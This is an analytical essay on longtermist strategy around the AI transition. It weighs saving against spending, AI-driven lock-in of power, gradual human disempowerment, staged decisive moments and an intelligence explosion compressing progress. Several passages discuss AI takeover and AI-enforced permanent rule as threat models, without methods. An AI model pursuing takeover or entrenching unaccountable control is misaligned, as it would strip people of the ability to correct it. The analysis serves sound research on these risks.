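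Sytsma's result on late action is more useful to a donor. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and tested what would have happened if the follower had intervened once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength effort to restrict the leader's computing power and slow its expansion prevented the gap in 6% of the runs with self-reinforcing AI progress and in 68% of the runs without it, though there were only about 80 of the latter. If AI does speed up its own development, it may be too late to act by the time the lead is obvious.

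Historical examples support sceptics of a permanent lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post accompanying the RAND report, cites Britain's dominance in machinery and America's in semiconductors, both of which eroded. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also warn that expecting a permanent lead could drive an all-out race. They propose making the AI industry resilient and deterring attacks instead.

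### Gradual loss of human influence

Humans could also lose their influence over later decisions without any person or AI trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. About 60% of American output pays for labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that can live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to become less responsive to their citizens, and revenue from AI could have the same effect everywhere.

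Each step towards this outcome could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company replaces its managers with AIs because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its army because it fears a rival's automated army. Attempts to protect people in one area may weaken them in another. For example, if the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, they have an income but lose the bargaining power they had as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

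Even the milder form would be a problem for savers. If a fund grew a hundredfold while the economy grew ten-thousandfold, its owners would be much richer but hold one-hundredth of their former share of the economy. They could still fund a great deal of research or charity, but would have much less influence in a contest over who governs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts of this kind describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss of influence worse, but Jedlička thinks they leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and social conflict. People may also react to the prospect of advanced AI before it arrives, so the path could branch or reverse. This is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about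 the later stages, when a state with automated police might not need to give way to a political movement.

The loss must also be permanent to count as gatekeeping. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they have no realistic means of getting it back. A population that has handed most decisions to AIs but can still replace them remains an actor at later moments, even if it rarely intervenes.

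### How early holders of power could stay in place

All past rulers have died, but MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A cure for ageing might also let biological rulers stay in power longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways first. In the Stalin example, the loyal copies would probably do more to keep him in power than his longer life would.

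Even mortal rulers could choose successors who agreed with them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs with designed preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. Moral views could also go unquestioned in a free society if each generation made the next one share them. Rulers might also alter their own minds to make their present beliefs unshakeable.

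Designed successors could still change as they learned. To prevent this, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could keep copies of its original AIs and consult a fresh one about any difficult decision, or ask many copies and follow the majority. They think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate unwanted drift, but they have no argument that rules out every source of it. They also assume that people have worked out how to give AIs lasting goals.

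Concentrated power removes another source of change, the outside world. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. Comparison with other countries can also weaken a regime. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign states to invade it or to compare unfavorably with. It could still split from within, unless its leaders had also made their subordinates reliably loyal.

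A ruler could secure lasting power in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because a group that can extend its rule faster than time runs out may never lose power.

A group's chance of keeping power for a long time depends heavily on whether its risk of losing power falls over time. A group with a constant 10% risk in each period has a 35% chance of lasting 10 periods, a 0.5% chance of lasting 50, and almost no chance of lasting 100. If it instead halves the risk each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of never losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or about 81%. Nearly all the danger comes in the first three periods, which it has an 83% chance of surviving.

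A falling risk of losing power does not always let a group keep it indefinitely. If the risk in each period were 10% divided by the period's number, so 10% in the first, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third and so on, the group would be certain to lose power eventually, although it would have nearly a one in four chance of lasting a million periods. If the risk halved at first but never fell below 0.1%, the group's chance of survival would halve about every 700 periods. However, the periods in MacAskill's example double in length. Even with a constant 10% risk in each, 27 of them would cover more than a billion years, and the group would have about a 6% chance of lasting through all of them.

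Nobody has measured these risks, so the 81% is only an illustration. It shows that permanent rule doesn't require perfect security at the start, and that opponents have by far their best chance in the first few periods. It is uncertain whether rulers could keep reducing the risk. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could handle most threats from within and from nature, but they accept that it might meet a more powerful alien civilisation.

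### Who decides and what they decide

Even if the AI transition permanently fixed who makes decisions, what they decide would remain open. A dictator might give up power, or reflect for a long time and come to different values. MacAskill accepts this but thinks such a change is less likely under a dictator than in an open society, because a dictator never has to answer a critic. He adds that dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. This is a good reply where one person holds all the power, because how they gained it is evidence of how they would use it, but it is much weaker for a coalition of democracies or a large group of shareholders.

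Several holders of power might also keep one another in check. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggested that if immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values fought indefinitely, natural selection might keep changing which values prevailed. The rivals could instead make peace, either through treaties that AIs enforce or because territory had become too hard to conquer. The transition would then have determined who the parties were, but they would still have to bargain over anything the peace did not cover.

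If most of humanity keeps some share of power, the transition does little to decide who acts later. People would still disagree about digital minds or the use of other planets, and the result would depend on later arguments, alliances and votes. AGI may also make less difference than either side expects. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "Not much" as one outcome, in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments carry on.

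Who makes the decisions also matters less if everyone who might make them would eventually reach the same views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that most people might agree about what is good after thinking for long enough, and that very few people might want to create an institution they could not later change. The gatekeeping argument is strongest if neither is true, so that the early holders have different values, still disagree after reflection, and are willing to make their values permanent.

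The argument also has to explain what is special about this transition, because every generation affects who will hold power in the next. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have shaped the very long-run future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds the founders' liberal values into the institutions that follow. Yet the constitution they wrote protected slavery, and later Americans abolished it. The founders helped determine which people and institutions would make that decision, but not what they would decide. AI could make early choices harder to reverse, but that depends on what would make those choices persist and doesn't follow merely from the transition coming first.

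A transition can therefore narrow the set of later actors without fixing the outcome. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes a case in which countries without their own frontier AI permanently lose the economic and political leverage to compete. The countries and companies with frontier AI could still disagree about nearly everything. The outcome would be fixed if one group had permanent control and had either already decided what to do with it or created successors who would never reconsider.

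If the transition fixes the outcome, influence saved for afterwards is worth nothing, and longtermists should use all their influence beforehand. If it only narrows the set of actors, saving can still make sense for people who expect to have access to those who remain. A donor with a 40% chance of keeping that access should save a unit of resources only if, with access, it would do at least 2.5 times as much good as it would do now. A foundation in a country likely to lead in AI might reasonably put its chance higher than a foundation in a country likely to fall behind. Both could also spend something now on keeping the set of actors broad, which would make their savings more likely to be useful.

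People saving to spend before the decisive contest have to know when to stop, because a group could reach lock-in escape velocity before it had the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks this may already be possible. A donor who waits for clear evidence that someone is winning may miss the early periods, when opposition has its best chance.

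## The case for several decisive moments in succession

A middle position between saving nearly everything and spending it all on the AI transition is that the long-run future takes shape in stages, one of which is surviving the arrival of AI. The transition may largely determine who holds power afterwards, but whoever does would still have large decisions to make.

### Trajectory changes

This view grew out of a dispute about existential risk. Bostrom had proposed a rule, Maxipok, that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that the enormous size of the future makes it important to improve the future, but doesn't show that preventing catastrophes is the best way to do so. Smaller changes to civilisation's path of development might do as much good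 for the same effort. He called all changes to this path, large or small, trajectory changes.

*Past and future trajectory changes* uses "trajectory change" more narrowly, for improvements that don't come from preventing an existential catastrophe. Their effects must last extremely long and matter morally, and they must not have been going to happen a little later anyway. The telephone fails the last test, because Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for one on the same day in 1876. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives a reason to expect that some changes would pass it. If a society could settle into any of several long-term equilibria, early actions may determine which one it reaches.

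Bostrom replied to Beckstead that a permanent lock-in to a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He accepted that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time.

### What Maxipok leaves out

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, calls this all-or-nothing assumption Dichotomy. If every likely future is either nearly worthless or extremely good, and nothing we do can produce a future in between, there is little point in changing anything except the chance of catastrophe.

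To show what else an action might do, the paper splits its effect into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and b for wasting the same time or money. The gain from the action is then:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The part containing Pₓ − P_b is the action's existential impact, which comes from making a catastrophe less likely. The part containing Kₓ − K_b is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

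Existential impact and trajectory impact can conflict. In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the right choice.

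Readers of *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum summary of the paper, raised some fair objections. One pointed out that Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so a critic has to show that another rule would work better in practice. Another thought that the United States, China and Russia could more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values to lock in. The paper proposes replacing Maxipok with work on "grand challenges", which are events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. It is much harder to tell whether a decision meets that threshold than whether it might kill everyone.

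The reader who defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb also suggested that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the possible value. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would mean preparing for a bad constitution as well as for a pandemic. This is compatible with the staged view, which is about when the large losses might happen, whatever they are called.

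### How much each stage settles

On the staged view, a decisive moment is when uncertainty about the value of the future drops sharply. Variance is one way to measure the drop. Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of AI. If it survives, there is a 30% chance of a good settlement, which makes the future worth 1, and a 70% chance of a poor one, which makes it worth 0.1. If it doesn't survive, the future is worth 0.

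The variance at the start is about 0.158. News of a catastrophe would reduce it to zero. News of survival would raise it slightly, to 0.170, because the good and poor settlements would both still be possible. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected variance of 0.136 after the survival stage. On average, that stage removes about 14% of the variance, and the settlement removes the other 86%.

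MacAskill's estimate that the variance will fall by about a third this century is also an expected value. Since he attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction or AI takeover, those two would reduce today's variance by less than a sixth. The other events in his essay for Forethought include the creation of institutions that AIs enforce, a global concentration of power, widespread space settlement and the first immortal people, but he doesn't say how much each contributes.

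Extinction contributes little partly because MacAskill doubts that it would leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle the region. Preventing human extinction might therefore be worth about 75% less than it first appears. In a comment on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%, and the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%. The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, since a "meaningful" effect could be far smaller than the loss of everything.

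An expected fall of a third does not by itself support the staged view. It could mean a one in three chance that a single event settles everything by 2100 and a two in three chance that nothing important gets settled. It could also mean that this century is certain to settle a third of what is uncertain and leave the rest for later. The average is the same, but only the gradual version involves several decisive moments. MacAskill's account of lock-in makes a gradual version plausible. A group might first secure its power and only later fix particular laws, or the world might commit to a few minimal moral norms that eventually lead to a more complete lock-in.

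The variance that would remain in 2100 is a reason to save only if someone could influence the result and had some idea which way to push it. Uncertainty can also disappear without anyone having influence. For example, scientists might discover whether it is easier to defend a star system than to conquer one. The answer could remove a great deal of uncertainty about the future, but nobody could change it.

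### Comparing survival with a good settlement

In the example, a future in which civilisation survives has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.0037. Raising the chance of a good settlement by one point adds 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 if civilisation survives, or 0.0072 after allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't. The gain from improving the settlement is nearly twice the gain from improving survival, a much smaller ratio than for variance, where the settlement removes six times as much.

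Each of these changes, made alone, would reverse the order:

| Assumption | In the example | A point of survival is worth more if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.8 | below 0.41 |
| Chance of a good settlement | 0.3 | above 0.69 |
| Value of a poor settlement | 0.1 | above 0.33 |
| Cost of a point of settlement, relative to a point of survival | 1 | above 1.95 |

A poor settlement could also be worse than nothing, for instance if it involved vast suffering. If its value were −0.5, the expected value of surviving would be −0.05, so it would be better to improve the settlement before trying to make survival more likely.

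MacAskill (2025) makes a similar comparison in *Better Futures*, with more extreme numbers. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that, if humanity survives, the future achieves only 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Raising that 10% to 11% does eight times as much good as raising the chance of survival to 81%. The 20% risk is illustrative, and he said in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that his own figure is a little lower.

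In a supplement, he and Trammell also consider how neglected and how tractable the two kinds of work are. They guess that improving the future given survival is 10 to 100 times more neglected than ensuring survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these factors roughly cancel out. Since they think the problem is about 100 times larger in scale, their guesses taken literally would make it by far the better cause. They conclude only that it is at least comparable to ensuring survival, presumably because they trust the tractability guess least.

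Some of MacAskill and Trammell's reasons for doubting tractability apply especially to later stages. Early work on the government of distant star systems, for example, is more likely to turn out irrelevant, its consequences are harder to predict, and AIs will do much of the work by the time the question becomes urgent. They think the expected value can often still be very high after a 90% discount. But in the example above, that discount would reduce the value of a point of settlement from 0.0072 to 0.0007, far below the 0.0037 for survival. The discount is for acting early, however, so someone who saved and acted when the decision arrived might avoid much of it, if they could still influence the decision.

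### Whether survival is enough

The example assumes that a good settlement is unlikely. If 90% of surviving civilisations would reach one anyway, a point of survival would be worth 0.0091, while a point of settlement would still be worth only 0.0072. Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best path by themselves therefore affects which of the two is worth more.

One argument for it is that people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their moral ones. Someone who owned a galaxy would have little use for another house, so even if they cared only slightly about doing good, they might devote nearly all their wealth to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants can never be fully satisfied, such as a desire to collect star systems or to be the richest person alive. People with moral aims could also have the wrong ones, and might, for example, build endless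 temples to a god who doesn't exist.

Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. A future might have a hundred billion people living happy, free lives on a restored Earth and beyond it. Few people would give that up for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that such a future is already close to the limit. However, a limit on goodness wouldn't imply a limit on badness, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems several times worse. Later decisions could therefore still make an enormous difference by preventing very bad futures.

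The value of the future might also fall between the extremes, because different groups could control different parts of space. If those who use resources well controlled 30% of them, the future might achieve about 30% of its potential, and a donor could try to raise that share. A reader of *Against Maxipok* replied that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, so nobody could change the total much. That is a good objection to supporting one group among millions, but a weaker objection to promoting a common rule that would bind them all.

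These replies make a good settlement look far from certain, but they don't support any particular probability. The order in the example reverses at a probability of 69%, which an optimist could reasonably believe.

### Whether the effects would wash out

Even if settlements matter a great deal at the time, their effects may not last. An action's effects "wash out" by a certain date if the action makes at most a negligible predictable difference to anything afterwards. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb 2021) models an altruist who receives signals about how much good two projects would do, one in the near term and one in the long term. The signals become noisier the further ahead the altruist tries to predict. If the noise grows quickly enough, the altruist should choose based on the near-term effects, however much is at stake later.

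In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson finds it very hard to believe that actions now could predictably affect the world in trillions of years. New technologies have often upset the balance of power, and AI should bring many of them at once. Extinction seems to her a much clearer case of a permanent effect.

Ben Millwood replied that preventing extinction has a lasting effect only if the risk later becomes very low. If civilisation faced a 10% risk every century, saving it once would give it about ten more centuries on average, not billions of years. People usually expect the risk to fall because humanity will spread through space, but that spread might also preserve institutions and values. He accepted that someone could still reasonably think survival is more likely to last than anything else.

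The objection also implies something many of its supporters would not want to accept. If we can't predict which civilisations will be better, we have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, since doing so mostly changes who runs the future rather than whether there is one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to judge an AI civilisation worse than a human one if we refuse to judge between American and Chinese dominance. This is only partly convincing, because it takes much less foresight to say that a universe full of paperclips would be bad than to say which of two governments would have better successors in a million years.

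The main positive reply is that AI-run institutions could last indefinitely by consulting copies of their original AIs. A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted this would work, because an AI that keeps learning may change the concepts it uses to express its goals. An old copy would help only if it could understand the new question.

The reply doesn't require a settlement to be certain to last. Suppose that if it didn't last, the long-run outcome would be the same whichever settlement people had chosen. In the example, a point of settlement would still be worth more than a point of survival as long as the chance of lasting was above 51%. At 10%, a point of survival would be worth about five times as much. But even if a settlement lasted, people might not have been able to tell in advance whether it was the better one. MacAskill accepts that this lowers his 50% figure, though he doesn't think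 it does so by enough to change the conclusion. His essay gives much more evidence that effects could last than that people could predict which ones would be good.

### Whether earlier stages are worth more

If a good future requires every stage to go well, the value of success at each stage depends on success at all the others. An extra percentage point of probability is therefore worth most at the stage where success is least likely, whether that stage comes early or late. This need not be survival, even though every later stage depends on it. Suppose the future is worth 1 if civilisation survives, adopts a fair constitution and treats digital minds well, with chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and is otherwise worth nothing. One more percentage point adds 0.002 for survival, 0.0032 for the constitution and 0.004 for digital minds.

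Early action gains an advantage when it also improves the chances at later stages. In the two-stage example, an action that raised the chance of survival by one percentage point and the chance of a good settlement by half a point would add about 0.0073, slightly more than raising the chance of a good settlement alone by a full point. A treaty that slowed AI development might help at both stages by giving engineers more time to make AIs safe and legislators more time to prepare. Influencing who holds power afterwards would affect later stages even more directly.

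Survival may also be worth less than it seems because, as MacAskill and Trammell point out, a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. They imagine two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of its potential, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve only 1%. Somebody who learns that they have prevented a catastrophe should be 95% confident that they live in the badly run world. The future they saved then has an expected value of 1.9% of its potential, not the 10% they would have assumed beforehand, so preventing the catastrophe did only about a fifth as much good.

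MacAskill and Trammell recommend dividing effort between survival and what comes after it. Because there are still few good opportunities to work on the later stages, they advise many people who want to contribute to build up skills or money first. They think money will be especially useful because the foundation Open Philanthropy would not want to fund many of these areas. But they warn that such work may take years to produce results, by which time superintelligence might already exist.

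## The case that early and late decisive moments fall within one short period

AI could bring most of the early and late decisive moments close together. The choice between acting now and saving for later seems stark partly because people imagine those moments far apart. Suppose that the arrival of AGI, the contest over who governs, the first laws on digital minds and the first large claims in space all came within fifteen years. One person could then work on all of them, and a donor would only have to decide how to spread donations over part of a lifetime.

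### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow it down. They measure a century's worth at roughly the rate of progress over the last hundred years.

They begin by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much. When they wrote, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of any given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Multiplied together, these give a 25-fold annual increase in AI research effort, which is a rise of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate, before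 counting any gain from smarter models.

This growth hardly affects the total while AI does little of the research, but that stage can end quickly. If AI did one-hundredth as much research as humans and its effort grew 25-fold a year, it would do a quarter as much after one year and about six times as much after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably draw level with human researchers within two decades, and perhaps well within one. They then estimate how fast its effort would grow over the following decade:

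| Growth per year after AI draws level | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training models | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |

The conservative case assumes that companies have run out of electricity for larger training runs. It also assumes that AI does not improve its own software in a self-sustaining loop, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is about as likely as not. Even so, fivefold growth every year for ten years is about a ten-million-fold increase.

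Progress would rise by much less than research effort, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century's progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in effort. A rough check gives a similar figure. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold in a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time would multiply that by at least ten, to 500-fold or more.

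They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The conservative case still exceeds this a thousand times over. (Their text later describes conservative growth as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table, but the argument works with the lower figure.)

The conservative case has no self-improvement loop, so a common objection to predictions of an intelligence explosion does not apply to it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, AI probably won't jump to superintelligence within months, but a century of progress could still happen in a decade.

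The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because it assumes that more thinking can make up for slow physical work. If a tenth of the work in a field can't be sped up, progress in that field can be at most ten times as fast, however many AIs work on it, and if the share is three-tenths, the limit is about three times. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a century's worth of progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could offset slow progress in medicine or high-energy physics. They also expect AIs to design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

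This is a reasonable defence of the average, but later hinges depend on particular technologies. Laws on digital minds could become urgent as soon as software is good enough, whereas making large territorial claims in space requires rockets and factories. Compression could therefore bring some later moments much closer and leave others decades away.

### Institutions that keep human time

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. People land on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.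 His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. The difficulty is that some things don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as it did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the time to talk, learn and change their minds in response to each invention.

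Institutions would have the same problem. Governments negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982. At a tenfold pace, those nine years would contain ninety years' worth of technical change. Delegates who began writing rules for military aircraft in the compressed 1925 would finish in 1934, in a world with spy satellites and armed drones. A president's four-year term would span forty years' worth of change, so presidents would often have to handle technologies that nobody had mentioned in the campaign.

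This affects the order of decisive moments as well as their dates. If diplomats needed nine years to agree on who may claim an asteroid, they would have to start before anyone could reach it, and perhaps before AGI existed. Anyone who wanted to influence that agreement would have to act during the AI transition, even if the mining came much later.

### Current forecasts and evidence of faster research

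Forecasters now expect AI to take over research much sooner than they did when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in November 2026 that such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

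Lifland and colleagues took their main new evidence from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August forecasts had all put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

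OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives evidence from a second company. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may come from better delegation, because researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

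These findings are good evidence that the acceleration is real, but weaker evidence about dates. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The forecasters' views have also moved a lot within one year and could move back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one member's middle estimate for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August the group reported little further change.

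AI companies improving their models 1.7 times as fast is also far short of the whole world developing technology ten times as fast. Automating AI research would help to close that gap, but chemists would still need laboratories and engineers would still need to build things. OpenAI warned in its September *Research acceleration* report (2026) that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as its measures of agents' work. The November findings support an early start to the compressed period better than they support any estimate of how much would happen in it.

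### Attempts to stretch the period

If the period is dangerously short, people could try to lengthen it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. In November he announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.)

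This six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, then use those six weeks of discoveries when it starts.

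Rules that restrict the research itself do better. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets a similar result for superintelligence, but it uses the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland's estimate, so it is not independent confirmation. During each wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

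Larsen and Dean (2026) give the largest of these estimates in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that companies limit research on making AI more capable to 15% of their computing power, starting in January 2027, and roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They consider a year too short and would use it to negotiate something more durable. Lifland thinks a delay of many years is needed and probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

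An extra year could matter enormously to engineers trying to make AI safe or to legislators drafting a bill, but it would do little to restore the long gap that patient longtermists had in mind. Even if an agreement spread the century of progress over twenty years instead of ten, technology would still move five times as fast as usual, so a nine-year negotiation would span 45 years' worth of change. Successful pacing would probably give savers more time to prepare, though only a matter of years.

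### What would still take calendar time

The best argument against placing early and late decisive moments within one short period is that a technology can exist long before anyone has built much with it or agreed how to use it. Power stations and rocket factories take years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots will eventually build factories and more robots without human labour, which would let industry double repeatedly. But they accept that growth would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help make the first capable robots. Drug trials would still take time, because researchers would have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

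Legitimacy also takes time. People are more likely to accept a constitution if they have had a chance to read it, argue about it and vote on it, and AI can't do all of that for them. But politicians can move quickly when they have to. Delegates drafted the United States constitution in four months in 1787, and enough states ratified it within another year, though it could hardly have settled every dispute in that time.

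Changes in moral views have usually been slower. British campaigners founded a committee against the slave trade in 1787, but Parliament did not vote to abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833. Campaigners spent some of that time persuading people and some waiting for new generations. About 1% of the people in a rich country die each year, so after five years of extraordinary technical change roughly 95% of the original population would still be alive, most of them with the moral views they grew up with. AI could speed up the arguments without making people more willing to listen. If digital minds had votes, however, the electorate could change as fast as people could copy them.

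Research is unlikely to remove the limit that the speed of light places on space settlement. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so if nothing can travel faster than light, settling it will take at least tens of thousands of years, and probably much longer. Decisions that depend on what settlers find, or on how distant societies develop, can't all fall within one decade on Earth.

These limits show that the whole of later history won't fit into a few years, but the decisive choices could still be made in that time. Suppose a company can send self-replicating machines to the asteroids in 2035, but governments need until 2044 to agree on who owns what the machines mine. The company could settle much of the question by launching first. Slow institutions delay a decision only if someone can stop faster actors from making it for them. Similarly, people on Earth might write the rules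 for settling the galaxy before the first ship leaves, even if settlers then take millennia to reach most of it.

The claim that early and late decisive moments fall within one short period is therefore most convincing for decisions that software makes urgent or that a fast actor can settle alone, and least convincing where the outcome depends on many people changing their minds or on events in distant star systems.

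### Waiting five years or five centuries

A short wait leaves less time for investments to grow, but it also changes who does the saving and what they can save. Patient longtermists usually discuss only the first effect.

Someone who saves for five years can spend the money themselves. They can still use their expertise, reputation and friendships at the later moment, and they will probably still know some of the people making the decisions. Someone who saves for five centuries has to leave everything to an institution and trust that future trustees will share their aims and that future governments will respect the institution's property. They can pass on very little besides money, written knowledge and rules.

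The savings are also much more likely to survive a short wait than a long one. If the chance of losing them, or of losing any way to use them, were 1% a year, they would have a 95% chance of surviving five years but less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. But five years of AI transition could be far more dangerous than five ordinary years. If they carried as much risk as fifty ordinary years, the chance of survival would be about 60%. That is still nearly a hundred times the chance of surviving 500 ordinary years, but it is too low to consider a short wait safe.

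MacAskill's European in 1600 lacked centuries of both science and moral argument. A donor who waits five years while technology advances at ten times the usual pace could gain fifty years' worth of technical knowledge, and might learn which AI safety methods work or how strong a lead one country has. But they would have only five years to live with new moral ideas and hear other people's objections. The case for a short wait is therefore strongest when the donor lacks a technical fact, and weaker when they doubt their own values.

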